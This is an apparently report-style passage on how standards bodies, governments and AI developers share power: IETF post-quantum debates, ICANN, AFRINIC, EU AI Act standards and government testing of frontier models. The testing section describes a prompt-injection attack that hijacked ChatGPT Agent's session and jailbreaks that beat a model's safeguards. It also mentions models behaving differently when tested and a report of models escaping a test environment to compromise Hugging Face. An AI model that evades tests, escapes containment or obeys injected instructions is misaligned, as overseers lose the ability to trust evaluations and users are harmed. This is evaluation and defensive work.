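Opponents reply that the elliptic-curve half protects sessions if someone finds a weakness in ML-KEM before anyone builds a quantum computer. Lee says this protection adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. The public key for the middle-sized version of ML-KEM is 1,184 bytes, so the hybrid adds under 3% to its size. Ivezic stresses that a break would expose every session recorded since the site started using ML-KEM alone. The cryptographer Tanja Lange doubts that an Informational label and an "N" in a table will stop buyers from reading an RFC as approval.

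Lower stakes may explain why a related document on digital signatures progressed more easily. A forged signature has to fool a computer while the connection is opening, so breaking the signature scheme later would not reveal old sessions. The IESG approved the document on 8 July 2026, and its *Document Action* records a ratio of 4:1 in favour after about 275 messages.

Dual EC also came up. The privacy researcher Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that one computer in ML-KEM sends the other a value straight from its random-number generator, which could help an attacker if the generator were bad. Rich Salz, who had opposed adoption in 2025, answered in the same thread as Lee that TLS already exposes such values elsewhere. The authors still added a passage on randomness that cites research on exploiting Dual EC.

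#### The NSA's part in it

Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who leads the opposition, designed the elliptic curve in the most widely used hybrid. In his blog post *NSA and IETF, part 9* (cr.yp.to, 2026), he counts 82 objectors in the third call and names six NSA employees among the supporters. According to a campaign page on the same site (2026), one of the six, Mike Jenkins, had never posted to the group's mailing list before, though this is within the rules. The page also urged its readers to join the list and object. Peter Gutmann (2026), a computer scientist in Auckland, wrote that both sides had tried to stack what was in effect a vote.

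It is impossible to tell how much the six mattered, because the chairs gave weight to established participants and people with demonstrated expertise but did not publish who was in that group. Jenkins would not have qualified as an established participant, though an NSA cryptographer could easily qualify as an expert. The agency's purchasing rules probably mattered more than its employees' messages, because the rules created some of the demand the chairs cited.

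Bernstein suspects that the NSA wants a weaker option on the market. A commenter in Hacker News' *NSA and IETF, Part 2* (2025) called the theory senseless, because ML-KEM has no place to hide a backdoor and the NSA requires it for its own top secret information. Unlike Dual EC, ML-KEM also came out of an open international competition. These points are stronger evidence against a planted backdoor than against the possibility that the NSA knows a general weakness in lattices and protects its own traffic in additional ways. Nobody has produced evidence for either suspicion, but the NSA's past makes the second hard to dispel.

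Officials were on both sides. cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 8* (2026) lists the European Commission's lead official on post-quantum cryptography, Fabiana Da Pieve, among the objectors. Hours after the chairs announced rough consensus on 19 July, she asked for the numbers and method behind that finding. Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, replied the next day that no fixed threshold defines rough consensus and that the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis". ICANN's Board could not have answered governments' formal advice that way, because it must give reasons when it departs from that advice. Ivezic thinks the group reached a defensible result but faults the chairs for publishing a fraction they would not explain. That seems fair, because chairs may use judgment, but other participants cannot check a number without knowing whom it covers.

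#### Where the draft stands

The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) opened the draft to comments from the whole IETF on 30 July. On 12 August, the day before comments closed, *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review* rated it "Ready". The reviewer, Alexey Melnikov, had co-chaired the cryptography research group after Igoe. The decision then passed to the IESG.

Bernstein expected approval and was already planning appeals. The IESG and the IAB had answered or denied three of his earlier ones between October 2025 and June 2026. He objects that most IAB members work for defence contractors, but he counts employees of Google, Cisco and Comcast, and a test that broad would disqualify much of the American technology industry. His complaint about delay is better founded. He wrote to the Internet Society in December 2025 that the procedures were inadequate, and its trustees planned to discuss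 in late July 2026 how to handle the complaint.

News from outside the IETF has since made the argument more pressing. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published research on attacking lattice cryptography. *iroh, the NSA and PQC* (dig, 2026), a post for a networking company, explains that the attack needs a quantum computer and would take far too much computation to be practical against ML-KEM as NIST standardised it. Two days later the NSA and two other US government offices disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some deployed cryptography. They did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate, widespread threat. The NSA also advised a faster move to post-quantum methods, which suggests that the discoveries affect older systems. Until the details are public, a hybrid is the safer choice because it still protects users if only one of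 its two halves fails.

NIST wrote one short statement with no technical details. Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the most useful source of technical information has been the NSA, which much of the field regards as a malicious actor. Many cryptographers therefore rely on information from an agency they do not trust, and they are poorly placed to check it.

### Who does the work

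Open participation favours people with time, and companies can employ engineers to take part full time. Bucknall and colleagues cite research showing that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts for RFCs from 2010 to 2019. A handful of companies have proposed many of the key protocols. Critics also say the working culture is confrontational and puts off non-profit organisations.

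In a post on the February last call, Bernstein similarly complains that the process rewards "those who can afford to keep showing up" (cr.yp.to, 2026). He meant defence money and large companies, but he has also kept participating, and the draft gained extra warnings partly because he and other objectors did. A government could do the same by paying a few engineers to spend years on one working group. This would cost little relative to a public budget and might achieve more than six messages of support near the end. A small state with no specialists to spare could not do this, whereas at ICANN it would at least have a seat on the GAC.

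### Fewer ways in at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the Model Context Protocol, is harder for ordinary participants to influence than the IETF. Its charter caps the top tier at eight members, and AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have filled those places since the start. These companies sit on the governing board and hold every member seat on the technical committee. A public agency that paid to join the next tier down would have only a share in one board seat.

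Contributors to the protocol can become maintainers. Above them, six core maintainers make the technical decisions, and two lead maintainers have final authority for life. Bucknall and colleagues found that all the protocol's leaders worked for the eight companies. Contributors cannot remove a lead maintainer, and only the lead maintainers may propose changes to how the project runs. Similar projects are more open. Active contributors to Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software, elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. The core maintainers of PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, can remove their lead by a supermajority vote.

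One advantage of concentrated control is speed. The IETF spent more than sixteen months on one optional document, and a small team can fix a security problem faster, but only if it chooses to. In April 2026 the security company OX Security disclosed that the protocol's official software passes certain commands to a computer's operating system without checking them, so an attacker who could alter a user's settings could run harmful code. One proposed remedy was to launch only verified programs. Anthropic replied that the behavior was not a flaw in the protocol, which assumes that the settings are trustworthy, and left the safeguards to the developers of each application. The remedy would have broken every existing program that connects in this way, so the refusal was not unreasonable.

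A government security agency that disagreed could submit the same remedy and argue for it. If the lead maintainers refused, the agency could not appeal to a separate body, petition for their removal or volunteer for a committee that chooses their successors. NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026 and works with industry-led projects, which gives American officials a regular point of contact but no say in the maintainers' decision. Reserving a seat for public agencies would mean amending the foundation's charter, and Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto an amendment for the first three years.

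## Outside leverage: law, purchasing, courts and rival forums

If the Model Context Protocol's lead maintainers rejected a security agency's fix, the agency could still tell ministries not to buy software without the fix, or the government could seek a law requiring it. Such steps are outside leverage because a state can take them without the standards body's agreement. A state can also sue, take the question to another forum or restrict exports, as the United States has done with some AI models.

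### Why an alternative gives advice more weight

A board that rejects advice has to consider how the adviser might respond. BTW Media counts this among the drawbacks of rejecting advice from ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). Governments can still regulate registries and registrars at home, so those companies may face different laws in different countries if the Board rejects the advice.

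Suppose, with invented figures, that the checks on domain owners that governments asked for in Bali would cost registrars $10 million a year under a single ICANN rule and $30 million under separate national laws. If registrars see a 20% chance of separate laws, they expect refusing the ICANN rule to cost them $6 million, so they refuse. At 50%, the expected cost of refusing is $15 million, so accepting is cheaper. They should accept once the chance passes one in three, even if governments' arguments about fraud stay the same.

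A threat to legislate works only if registrars believe it. Passing a law takes time and political support, and a small country that imposes costly checks may just send customers to registrars abroad. A government with a large market is more convincing because few registrars can afford to leave that market. Registrars must also expect that conceding will make the law less likely, since they gain nothing by giving way to governments that will legislate anyway.

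### A law that overrides: domain owners' records

Until 2018, ICANN's contracts required registrars to publish the name, address, email and phone number of every domain owner in a lookup service called WHOIS. Police and trademark lawyers relied on it, and European privacy regulators had objected to it for years. The GAC adopted principles on WHOIS in 2007 and often advised the Board to keep the records accurate and available.

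The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Registrars could no longer obey both the law and their ICANN contracts. ICANN's *Advisory Statement* (2018) warned that ICANN would be unable to enforce the contracts and that each company would decide for itself what to publish.

ICANN published three possible models in January 2018 and settled on one in March. A week later, the GAC advised the Board to keep as much of WHOIS as possible, to reconsider hiding owners' email addresses, and to treat companies differently from private individuals. On 17 May the Board adopted temporary rules that hid personal data, including owners' email addresses, from the public. Anyone with a legitimate interest could ask the registrar for the data, and others could reach the owner through a web form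 or an anonymised address.

According to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2018), the Board had already told governments that its approach was, or could look, inconsistent with some of their advice, and had prepared a scorecard of advice it might reject. The GAC asked for time to clarify its advice before any formal rejection, and the Board agreed. The new rules therefore took effect without the vote and negotiations that normally come with rejecting governments' consensus advice.

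European officials were on both sides of the WHOIS dispute. In January three European commissioners wrote to ICANN that the GAC's 2007 principles were important and that WHOIS needed to be preserved. The EU's data protection authorities, unlike the commissioners and the GAC, could fine registrars. In April they sent comments on the proposed model, and the Board cited their guidance when it explained why it might reject governments' advice.

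The law was much less useful for building a replacement. It limited what registrars could publish but did not set up a system through which police could request the rest. ICANN misjudged how much the law allowed. On the day the law took effect, ICANN sued EPAG, a German registrar that had stopped collecting separate technical and administrative contacts. Within a week, a court in Bonn refused to order EPAG to resume collecting them. The ICANN community's permanent policy took full effect only in August 2025.

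The EU has since legislated on part of what governments wanted from ICANN. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires member states to make registries and registrars verify domain owners' data and answer justified access requests within 72 hours. The directive gives European governments a domestic route if ICANN refuses, though it does not settle the timing question raised in Bali.

### The law of the host state

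#### California and .org

ICANN is a non-profit company in California, where the state's attorney general supervises charities. This power did not depend on the federal contract that ended in 2016. It became important in November 2019, when the Internet Society agreed to sell Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, to the investment firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion, according to Digital Watch's *The .org controversy*. Under the registry's contract, the sale required ICANN's consent, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold.

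In January 2020 the attorney general, Xavier Becerra, sent ICANN a subpoena. ICANN (2020) acknowledged publicly that it was subject to regulation by his office. Becerra (2020) urged ICANN to refuse in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, a letter sent on 15 April, five days before ICANN's deadline for a decision. He relied on ICANN's founding articles, which commit it to the global public interest, and on state laws that let the attorney general investigate whether a charity is keeping to its purposes. He objected that Ethos had no track record and that the registry would have to service a large loan. He also promised "whatever action necessary" to protect Californians and the non-profit community.

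The next day, ICANN and the registry moved the deadline to 4 May, and the Board refused consent on 30 April. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) describes the letter as one reason among several, and states that it "does not alone determine or require this outcome". ICANN had already sent the registry several rounds of questions, and more than 800 non-profits had signed a letter about the sale. The Board also doubted that a registry with $360 million of debt would remain stable.

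Even so, Becerra's letter probably mattered. The Board cited the promise of further action when it explained why refusal was reasonable. Domain Incite's *ICANN's .org decision was NOT unanimous, and it was made in secret* reports that two directors voted against refusing, including Avri Doria, who thought consent would serve the public interest better. Without the threat of a lawsuit from its own supervisor, the Board might have accepted stronger promises from Ethos instead of refusing.

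The Internet Society complained that ICANN had acted as a regulator, which it was never meant to be. *Preserving ICANN's Independence Through Bold Action, Not Inaction* (CircleID, 2020) opposed the sale but wanted the Board to refuse it for its own reasons and not because Becerra had asked. Those motives are hard to separate in practice, because Becerra's reasons were largely the same as those of the sale's other critics. The attorney general's power is also narrow. It covers whether ICANN keeps to its charitable purposes, so it would be of little use for ordering registrars to check domain owners' details. Kenya and France can sit on the GAC alongside the United States, but they have no equivalent power.

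#### Mauritius and AFRINIC

AFRINIC, which hands out internet addresses in Africa, is a private company in Mauritius. Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues (*AfriNIC*, 2026) stress that it serves a continent but has no international immunity, so Mauritian company law governs it as it would any local firm. Another private company, rather than a government, made the most use of that law.

Between 2013 and 2016 AFRINIC gave about 6.3 million IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by Lu Heng. Addresses of this older type have since become scarce and valuable. In 2021 AFRINIC accused the company of breaking its agreement and tried to take the addresses back. Cloud Innovation went to court, blocked the recovery and had AFRINIC's bank accounts frozen. By 2022 AFRINIC had no functioning board. The Supreme Court of Mauritius put the registry under a receiver, a court-appointed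 manager, in September 2023.

The receiver held a board election in June 2025. Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil?* (2025) reports that ICANN and a Tanzanian internet providers' association went to court beforehand, fearing that Cloud Innovation could control the new board. The court dismissed both challenges on 19 June. According to *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025) by ISPA, a South African industry association, the receiver annulled the election days later after complaints of voting fraud. Cloud Innovation then asked the court to wind up AFRINIC.

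AFRINIC (2025) reported that on 18 July the Mauritian prime minister had made it a "declared company", a status that puts a company under official investigation and, according to ISPA, protects it from being wound up during it. A week later, the president appointed a Supreme Court judge to investigate, according to CircleID's *Mauritius Steps In*. BTW Media's *Mauritian judge barred from investigating AFRINIC amid pre-election turmoil* reports that another judge of the same court soon stopped the investigation. Coverage of the dispute should be read with some care, since Lindqvist (2025), writing as ICANN's chief executive, warned AFRINIC's members about an outlet funded by Cloud Innovation's chief executive.

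AFRINIC's members elected a board in September 2025, but the receiver is still in place. Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026) reports that the board needed the receiver's consent to appoint a chief executive, who starts in January 2027. In March 2026 AFRINIC said its legal costs were in the millions of dollars and confirmed that it was still a "declared company". The court let ICANN join the winding-up case in May, according to AFRINIC (2026). The petition is expected back in court in February 2027, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*, which cites a judge and others close to the case.

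The parties still disagree about who is a member of the company. Nkosi (2026) reports in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* that the receiver has asked the registrar of companies to delete Cloud Innovation's entry as a member, while Cloud Innovation says a June 2025 court order requires the entry.

Mauritius gained some influence, because its prime minister's order kept the petition from ending AFRINIC quickly, and no other African government could have issued that order. But a government cannot direct what independent courts decide, and any company that can afford lawyers can use the country's laws. Other African governments depend on a legal system in which they have no special standing.

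### Purchasing: why HTTPS spread and OSI did not

The US government has twice tried to use its buying power to spread internet standards. It first promoted Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), the protocols that national delegations designed in the 1980s. From August 1990, a standard known as GOSIP required federal agencies to ask for OSI products when buying new network equipment. The European Community also told public buyers to specify international standards.

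Manufacturers sold OSI software because contracts required it. Agencies could buy TCP/IP alongside it, and they mostly used TCP/IP. The United States dropped the requirement in 1995. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that by then the growth of the World Wide Web after 1993 had made TCP/IP practically impossible to displace.

The second attempt was for HTTPS, which uses the IETF's TLS protocol to encrypt the connection between a browser and a website. In June 2015 the White House's Office of Management and Budget ordered agencies to use HTTPS on all public federal websites by the end of 2016, including sites that contractors ran for them. Many missed the deadline, and in October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave them 120 days to comply. HTTPS is now normal on federal sites.

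The main difference was how much an agency depended on others. Browsers already supported HTTPS, so an agency that switched protected its visitors at once, even if no other agency did. An agency that switched to OSI could exchange data only with organisations that had also switched, and the federal government, though a large customer, could not buy OSI equipment for the universities and companies its agencies needed to reach.

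Officials could also check the result more easily. Anyone can open a federal website and see whether it uses HTTPS, and the government published each agency's progress. The OSI rule applied to purchases, so an agency could comply by buying software it never switched on. HTTPS was getting cheaper too. The non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates, the files that prove a site's identity, to the public in December 2015. These certificates use a format called X.509, which Bucknall and colleagues name as the most notable survivor of the OSI effort.

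The federal order probably had a modest effect on the rest of the web. Google's Chrome browser began marking some unencrypted pages "Not secure" in 2017, which gave shops and newspapers a stronger reason to switch to HTTPS than anything on a government site. Buying power seems to work best when it speeds up a change that other users already want. The NSA's demand for ML-KEM without a second method is closer to HTTPS than to OSI, because the software existed before the IETF had finished debating the document.

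### Rival forums: "New IP" at the ITU

Governments that dislike a private body's answer can take the question to a body where they vote. In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese telephone companies and China's industry ministry proposed that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) study a new design for the internet's core protocols, called "New IP". They argued that existing protocols could not guarantee the short, predictable delays that remote surgery or holographic calls would need. Critics feared that the design would give network operators, and the states behind them, more control over individual users' connections.

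The ITU sent the proposal to the IETF in a liaison statement, and the IETF replied in March 2020. It saw no evidence that the existing protocols could not evolve to meet these needs, and warned that replacing them wholesale would split the internet into isolated networks. It also invited the proposal's supporters to bring their requirements to the IETF. They needed no government's approval to do so, but they would have to persuade engineers who had just rejected their main argument.

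New IP did not win consensus at the ITU, where the United States and European governments opposed it. Approval would not have ensured adoption, because ITU technical standards are voluntary and operators would still have had to replace working equipment. The ITU's reputation was also a disadvantage. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) cites criticism that the ITU's weak procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, which led some major American companies to leave.

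The prospect of a move has had more effect than this proposal. Washington gave up its stewardship of the domain name system partly to prevent a move, and ICANN now faces the same pressure in Africa. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, has proposed placing a council of state regulators over AFRINIC's community, and ICANN signed an agreement to support the alliance's work. Barhoumi and colleagues report that Milton Mueller, an internet governance professor, objected that ICANN was contradicting its own principles to gain political legitimacy in the region. Mueller doubted that anyone would accept such a council over the European registry.

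Smart Africa had an easier case to make than Huawei because AFRINIC had visibly failed its members, whereas the internet's protocols were still working. Governments are more likely to get a hearing in another forum when the original body cannot do its job.

### Laws that point to a standard

A legislature can also leave the details to a standards body and attach legal consequences to the result. Fort notes that voluntary standards can become binding if regulation refers to them. The European Union's harmonised standards are the most developed version of this approach.

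The European Commission asks one or more of three private European organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard that supports a particular law. A committee of member states must approve the request, and the organisation has a month to accept it. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, send experts and vote on the drafts. Governments do not vote. A 2022 EU law reserved the main decisions on requested standards for national standards bodies, mainly because companies could vote on them at ETSI.

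The Commission then assesses whether the standard meets the request. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, and authorities must then presume that a product built to the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Companies may use another method, but they have to prove that it works, and few want to do this if their competitors can simply follow the standard.

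The Commission can also accept only part of a standard. In January 2025 it cited three cybersecurity standards for devices that connect to the internet, but refused the presumption of conformity for products that let users go without a password, an option the manufacturers on the drafting committee had been content with. The case also shows the system's main weakness, because the EU had already postponed the underlying rules by a year while it waited for the standards.

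#### Late standards for the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in August 2024, follows this model for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first major draft, on how companies should manage quality, went out for public comment in October 2025. That month the two organisations also agreed to skip the final vote on standards that did well in the comment stage, hoping to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026.

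If the standards are late or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption. A company that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. This power strengthens the Commission's bargaining position, because the standards bodies know that it can do without them.

When the standards ran late, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, in November 2025, rather than using this power. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed on new dates of December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Writing the specifications would have required the same scarce experts and left companies little time to adapt. Because the standards bodies lost little by being late, the threat that the Commission will write its own specifications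 is weaker next time.

#### The code of practice

The 2023 request did not cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act provides for a code of practice for these models. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and the Commission and the member states found it adequate that August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

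| Text | Who writes it | What a company gains by following it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | A presumption that it complies | Late for high-risk systems, not yet requested for general-purpose models |
| Common specification | The Commission | A presumption that it complies | Not used for AI |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, under the Commission's guidance | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption | In use since August 2025 |

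The code's copyright chapter depends on the IETF standard for robots.txt, a file that a website can post to tell automated programs which pages they may collect. The practice dates from 1994, and the IETF published it as RFC 9309 in 2022, with a warning that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Nothing in the standard makes a company obey, but companies that sign the chapter promise to do so when they collect training data, and to follow later versions of the standard that the IETF shows to be workable.

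This gives the IETF some influence over how companies meet their duties under EU copyright law, though the Commission still decides whether the code is adequate. In December 2025 the Commission also began consulting on which other methods companies should recognise for opting out of AI training. Robots.txt lets a site block a particular program but cannot express that a page may appear in search results and not in training data. The IETF set up a working group in early 2025 to write a vocabulary for such preferences, but the group missed its first target that August. The Commission can influence how sites opt out by choosing among standards, without joining the IETF's debate, but it still needs someone to write a good standard.

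The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it must assess four risks in particular: help with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. They must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, usually let outside evaluators test them too, and report serious incidents. The code requires signatories to have an evaluation protocol but lets them choose most of the details of the tests.

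Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through the company's interface or its source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to the code's signatories and to Meta, which did not sign. A company that has not signed must find another way to show the Commission that it complies, and it cannot rely on a harmonised standard because none exists.

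## Governments as testers of frontier models

The European Commission can order a company to let it test a general-purpose model, but the main American and British testing institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, need the developer's agreement. They tell the developer what they found and recommend fixes, and the developer decides what to do. In one respect they have less power than governments have at ICANN, because ICANN's board must give reasons for rejecting governments' advice and developers don't have to.

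### What the institutes may do

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its present name in 2026.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. The evaluations focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. None of the centre's listed tasks lets it demand access to a model, or delay or forbid a release. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary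 regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Companies may trust it more because of that duty, but outsiders may wonder how readily it would publish a damaging result about an American model.

UK AISI is part of a government department and has been testing models since 2023. It is not a regulator and has no legal power over developers. It publishes some of its methods and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

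Neither institute needs permission to test a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. In 2026 CAISI assessed the open-weight Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. In July the two institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model a software vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The drawback of testing without an agreement is that the developer has promised nothing and may not want to hear the result.

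### From access to response: Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Anthropic then let the US and UK AI Safety Institutes test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before its launch on 22 October 2024.

The institutes tested the model's knowledge of biology, its skill at hacking, its skill at software and AI development, and how well its safeguards resisted misuse. They ran the same tests on three models already available, the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, to see whether the new model added anything.

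The Americans found that the new model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, and the best older model solved 35%. That is 13 challenges against 14, a difference too small to mean much. The British used a different set, partly written in-house. On tasks they rated as apprentice-level in cybersecurity, the new model succeeded 36% of the time and the best older model 29%. They also found the new model slightly ahead on software engineering, at 66% to 64%.

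The safeguards did worse. The American institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model answer something it should refuse, and most of them worked.

Anthropic released the model anyway. It said that the joint testing had taken place and that its own assessment supported keeping its existing level of protection. The institutes published their results in November, about four weeks after customers started using the model. The decision was not reckless by the standards of the time, because other companies' models had the same weakness and nobody knew how to remove it. But there is little sign that Anthropic did anything differently because of the test.

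OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for a user, is a better example of influence. OpenAI gave the American centre early access in July 2025 so its staff could learn how the system worked, and they kept attacking it after the launch. They found two new security flaws. By combining these with a trick that makes an AI agent follow an attacker's instructions, they could take over the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

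OpenAI could fix its flaws quickly and had a strong incentive to, because customers would have blamed it for a break-in. Anthropic would have had to delay a product over a problem its competitors also had. The testers had the same authority in both cases.

### How an evaluation protocol gets written

An evaluator testing whether a model is dangerous has to define danger in measurable terms. According to NIST, many evaluations of AI systems do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

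NIST is trying to improve this with its draft AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a computer can mark. It announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's three parts cover choosing aims and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST based it partly on its experience of testing models with American companies.

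The usual roles are reversed here, because the government wrote the text and companies, researchers and anyone else could advise on it by email until 31 March. NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments, and unlike the ICANN Board, it has no duty to negotiate over the advice it receives.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that average accuracy hides how a system fails. Two models can have the same score even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. The Princeton researchers had measured the reliability of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with every task run five times. Accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but by their measure reliability had improved only marginally. They wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement,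 whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also wanted evaluators to reword the instructions and vary the conditions.

On 24 November NIST opened comments on a second draft, SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is short for super intelligence, the phrase the administration now uses in place of AI. The draft covers a different kind of test, which measures uplift, or how much better people do a task, possibly a harmful one, with a model than without it. Evaluators usually divide volunteers at random into two groups, give only one group the model, and compare their work. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, a month longer than NIST allowed for the benchmark draft.

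An uplift study measures what people can do with a model, which is closer to what worries governments than what the model can do alone. But it is slower and more expensive, and it needs volunteers with the right level of skill.

### Four choices that decide the result

#### The task set

The hacking results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much a model's score depends on the tasks. The new model was slightly behind on the American set and clearly ahead on the British one. Neither institute made a mistake, because apprentice-level tasks and public competition puzzles test different samples of hacking. Neither kind of task closely resembles breaking into a real company.

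Tasks also become less useful over time. When they are too easy, all strong models score near the top and the test no longer separates them, and when they are public, a developer may have trained on them, deliberately or not. NIST has therefore started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

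Private companies write some of the task sets that governments use. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which the data company Scale AI produced to help government agencies judge the risks that models pose in chemistry. In 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale. That is a good reason for someone else to check the benchmark, though it does not make the benchmark unsound.

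#### Effort spent drawing out ability

A model often scores low on a test because the tester's instructions were poor. Evaluators therefore try different instructions, allow more reasoning time and supply tools, a practice they call elicitation.

A test's result depends on how many attempts it allows. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each try, and the tries are independent. It has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 92% chance in fifty. The model would look harmless under a protocol that allows one try, though an attacker would try more than once.

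The Princeton researchers were thinking mostly of customers who need dependable software, but their distinction between kinds of failure also matters here. A single run of a hacking test would not distinguish a model that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that has an even chance of solving each task, because both would score about 50%. With ten attempts at each task, the first would still score 50%, while the second would score about 99.9%.

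Too much effort can overstate a model's ability, because someone who keeps adjusting the instructions until the score on a particular set of tasks goes up may have found a trick that works only on those tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends dividing the tasks. Evaluators look at two to five by hand, adjust their method on 70–80% of them, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. These shares are a rule of thumb. With a set of 40 challenges, only eight to twelve would be left for the final score, each worth 8 to 13 percentage points, so a small test set can't support both careful elicitation and a precise result.

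Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get out of it. It is usually more important for a government to know what a criminal could get after finding a jailbreak, which testers learn by testing with the safeguards off. Only the developer can supply a closed model without its safeguards.

Models can also cheat or behave differently when they notice signs of a test. Under the network's guidance, evaluators should cut off internet access unless the task needs it, and read records of what the model did. These precautions also matter for safety. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

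#### The baseline

Uplift depends as much on how people score without the model as on how they score with it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had the model averaged 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Each average had a margin of error of 13 points. If the internet-only group's true average was 12%, the same 63% would be an uplift of more than five times, and if it was 38%, the uplift would be less than two.

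The choice of volunteers can change the result just as much. Experts may do well without help and gain little, and complete beginners may be unable to use the model's answers. Someone who wanted a study to show low uplift could choose either group without breaking any rule.

#### The threshold

Someone then has to decide which result should cause alarm. Claude Opus 4's result was between two and three times the baseline, so it would have passed a threshold set at twice the baseline but not one set at three times. Anthropic, which had itself chosen the test, the volunteers and the threshold, concluded that it couldn't rule out a serious risk and released the model with stricter protections.

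Governments have published much less about thresholds than about methods. The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so two testers could follow it, get the same score and disagree on whether a model was safe to release. For public tests, developers still largely make that decision. The United States government now has a threshold for hacking ability, but it is classified.

### A network of institutes

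The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

The network cannot require anything of companies or its own members. Its guidance spreads when evaluators find it useful, much as an IETF standard does. In December 2025 CAISSI, under its earlier name, hosted the members and some industry representatives in San Diego. The network published the points they agreed on and the open questions in February 2026, and the fuller guidance on automated evaluation followed in July.

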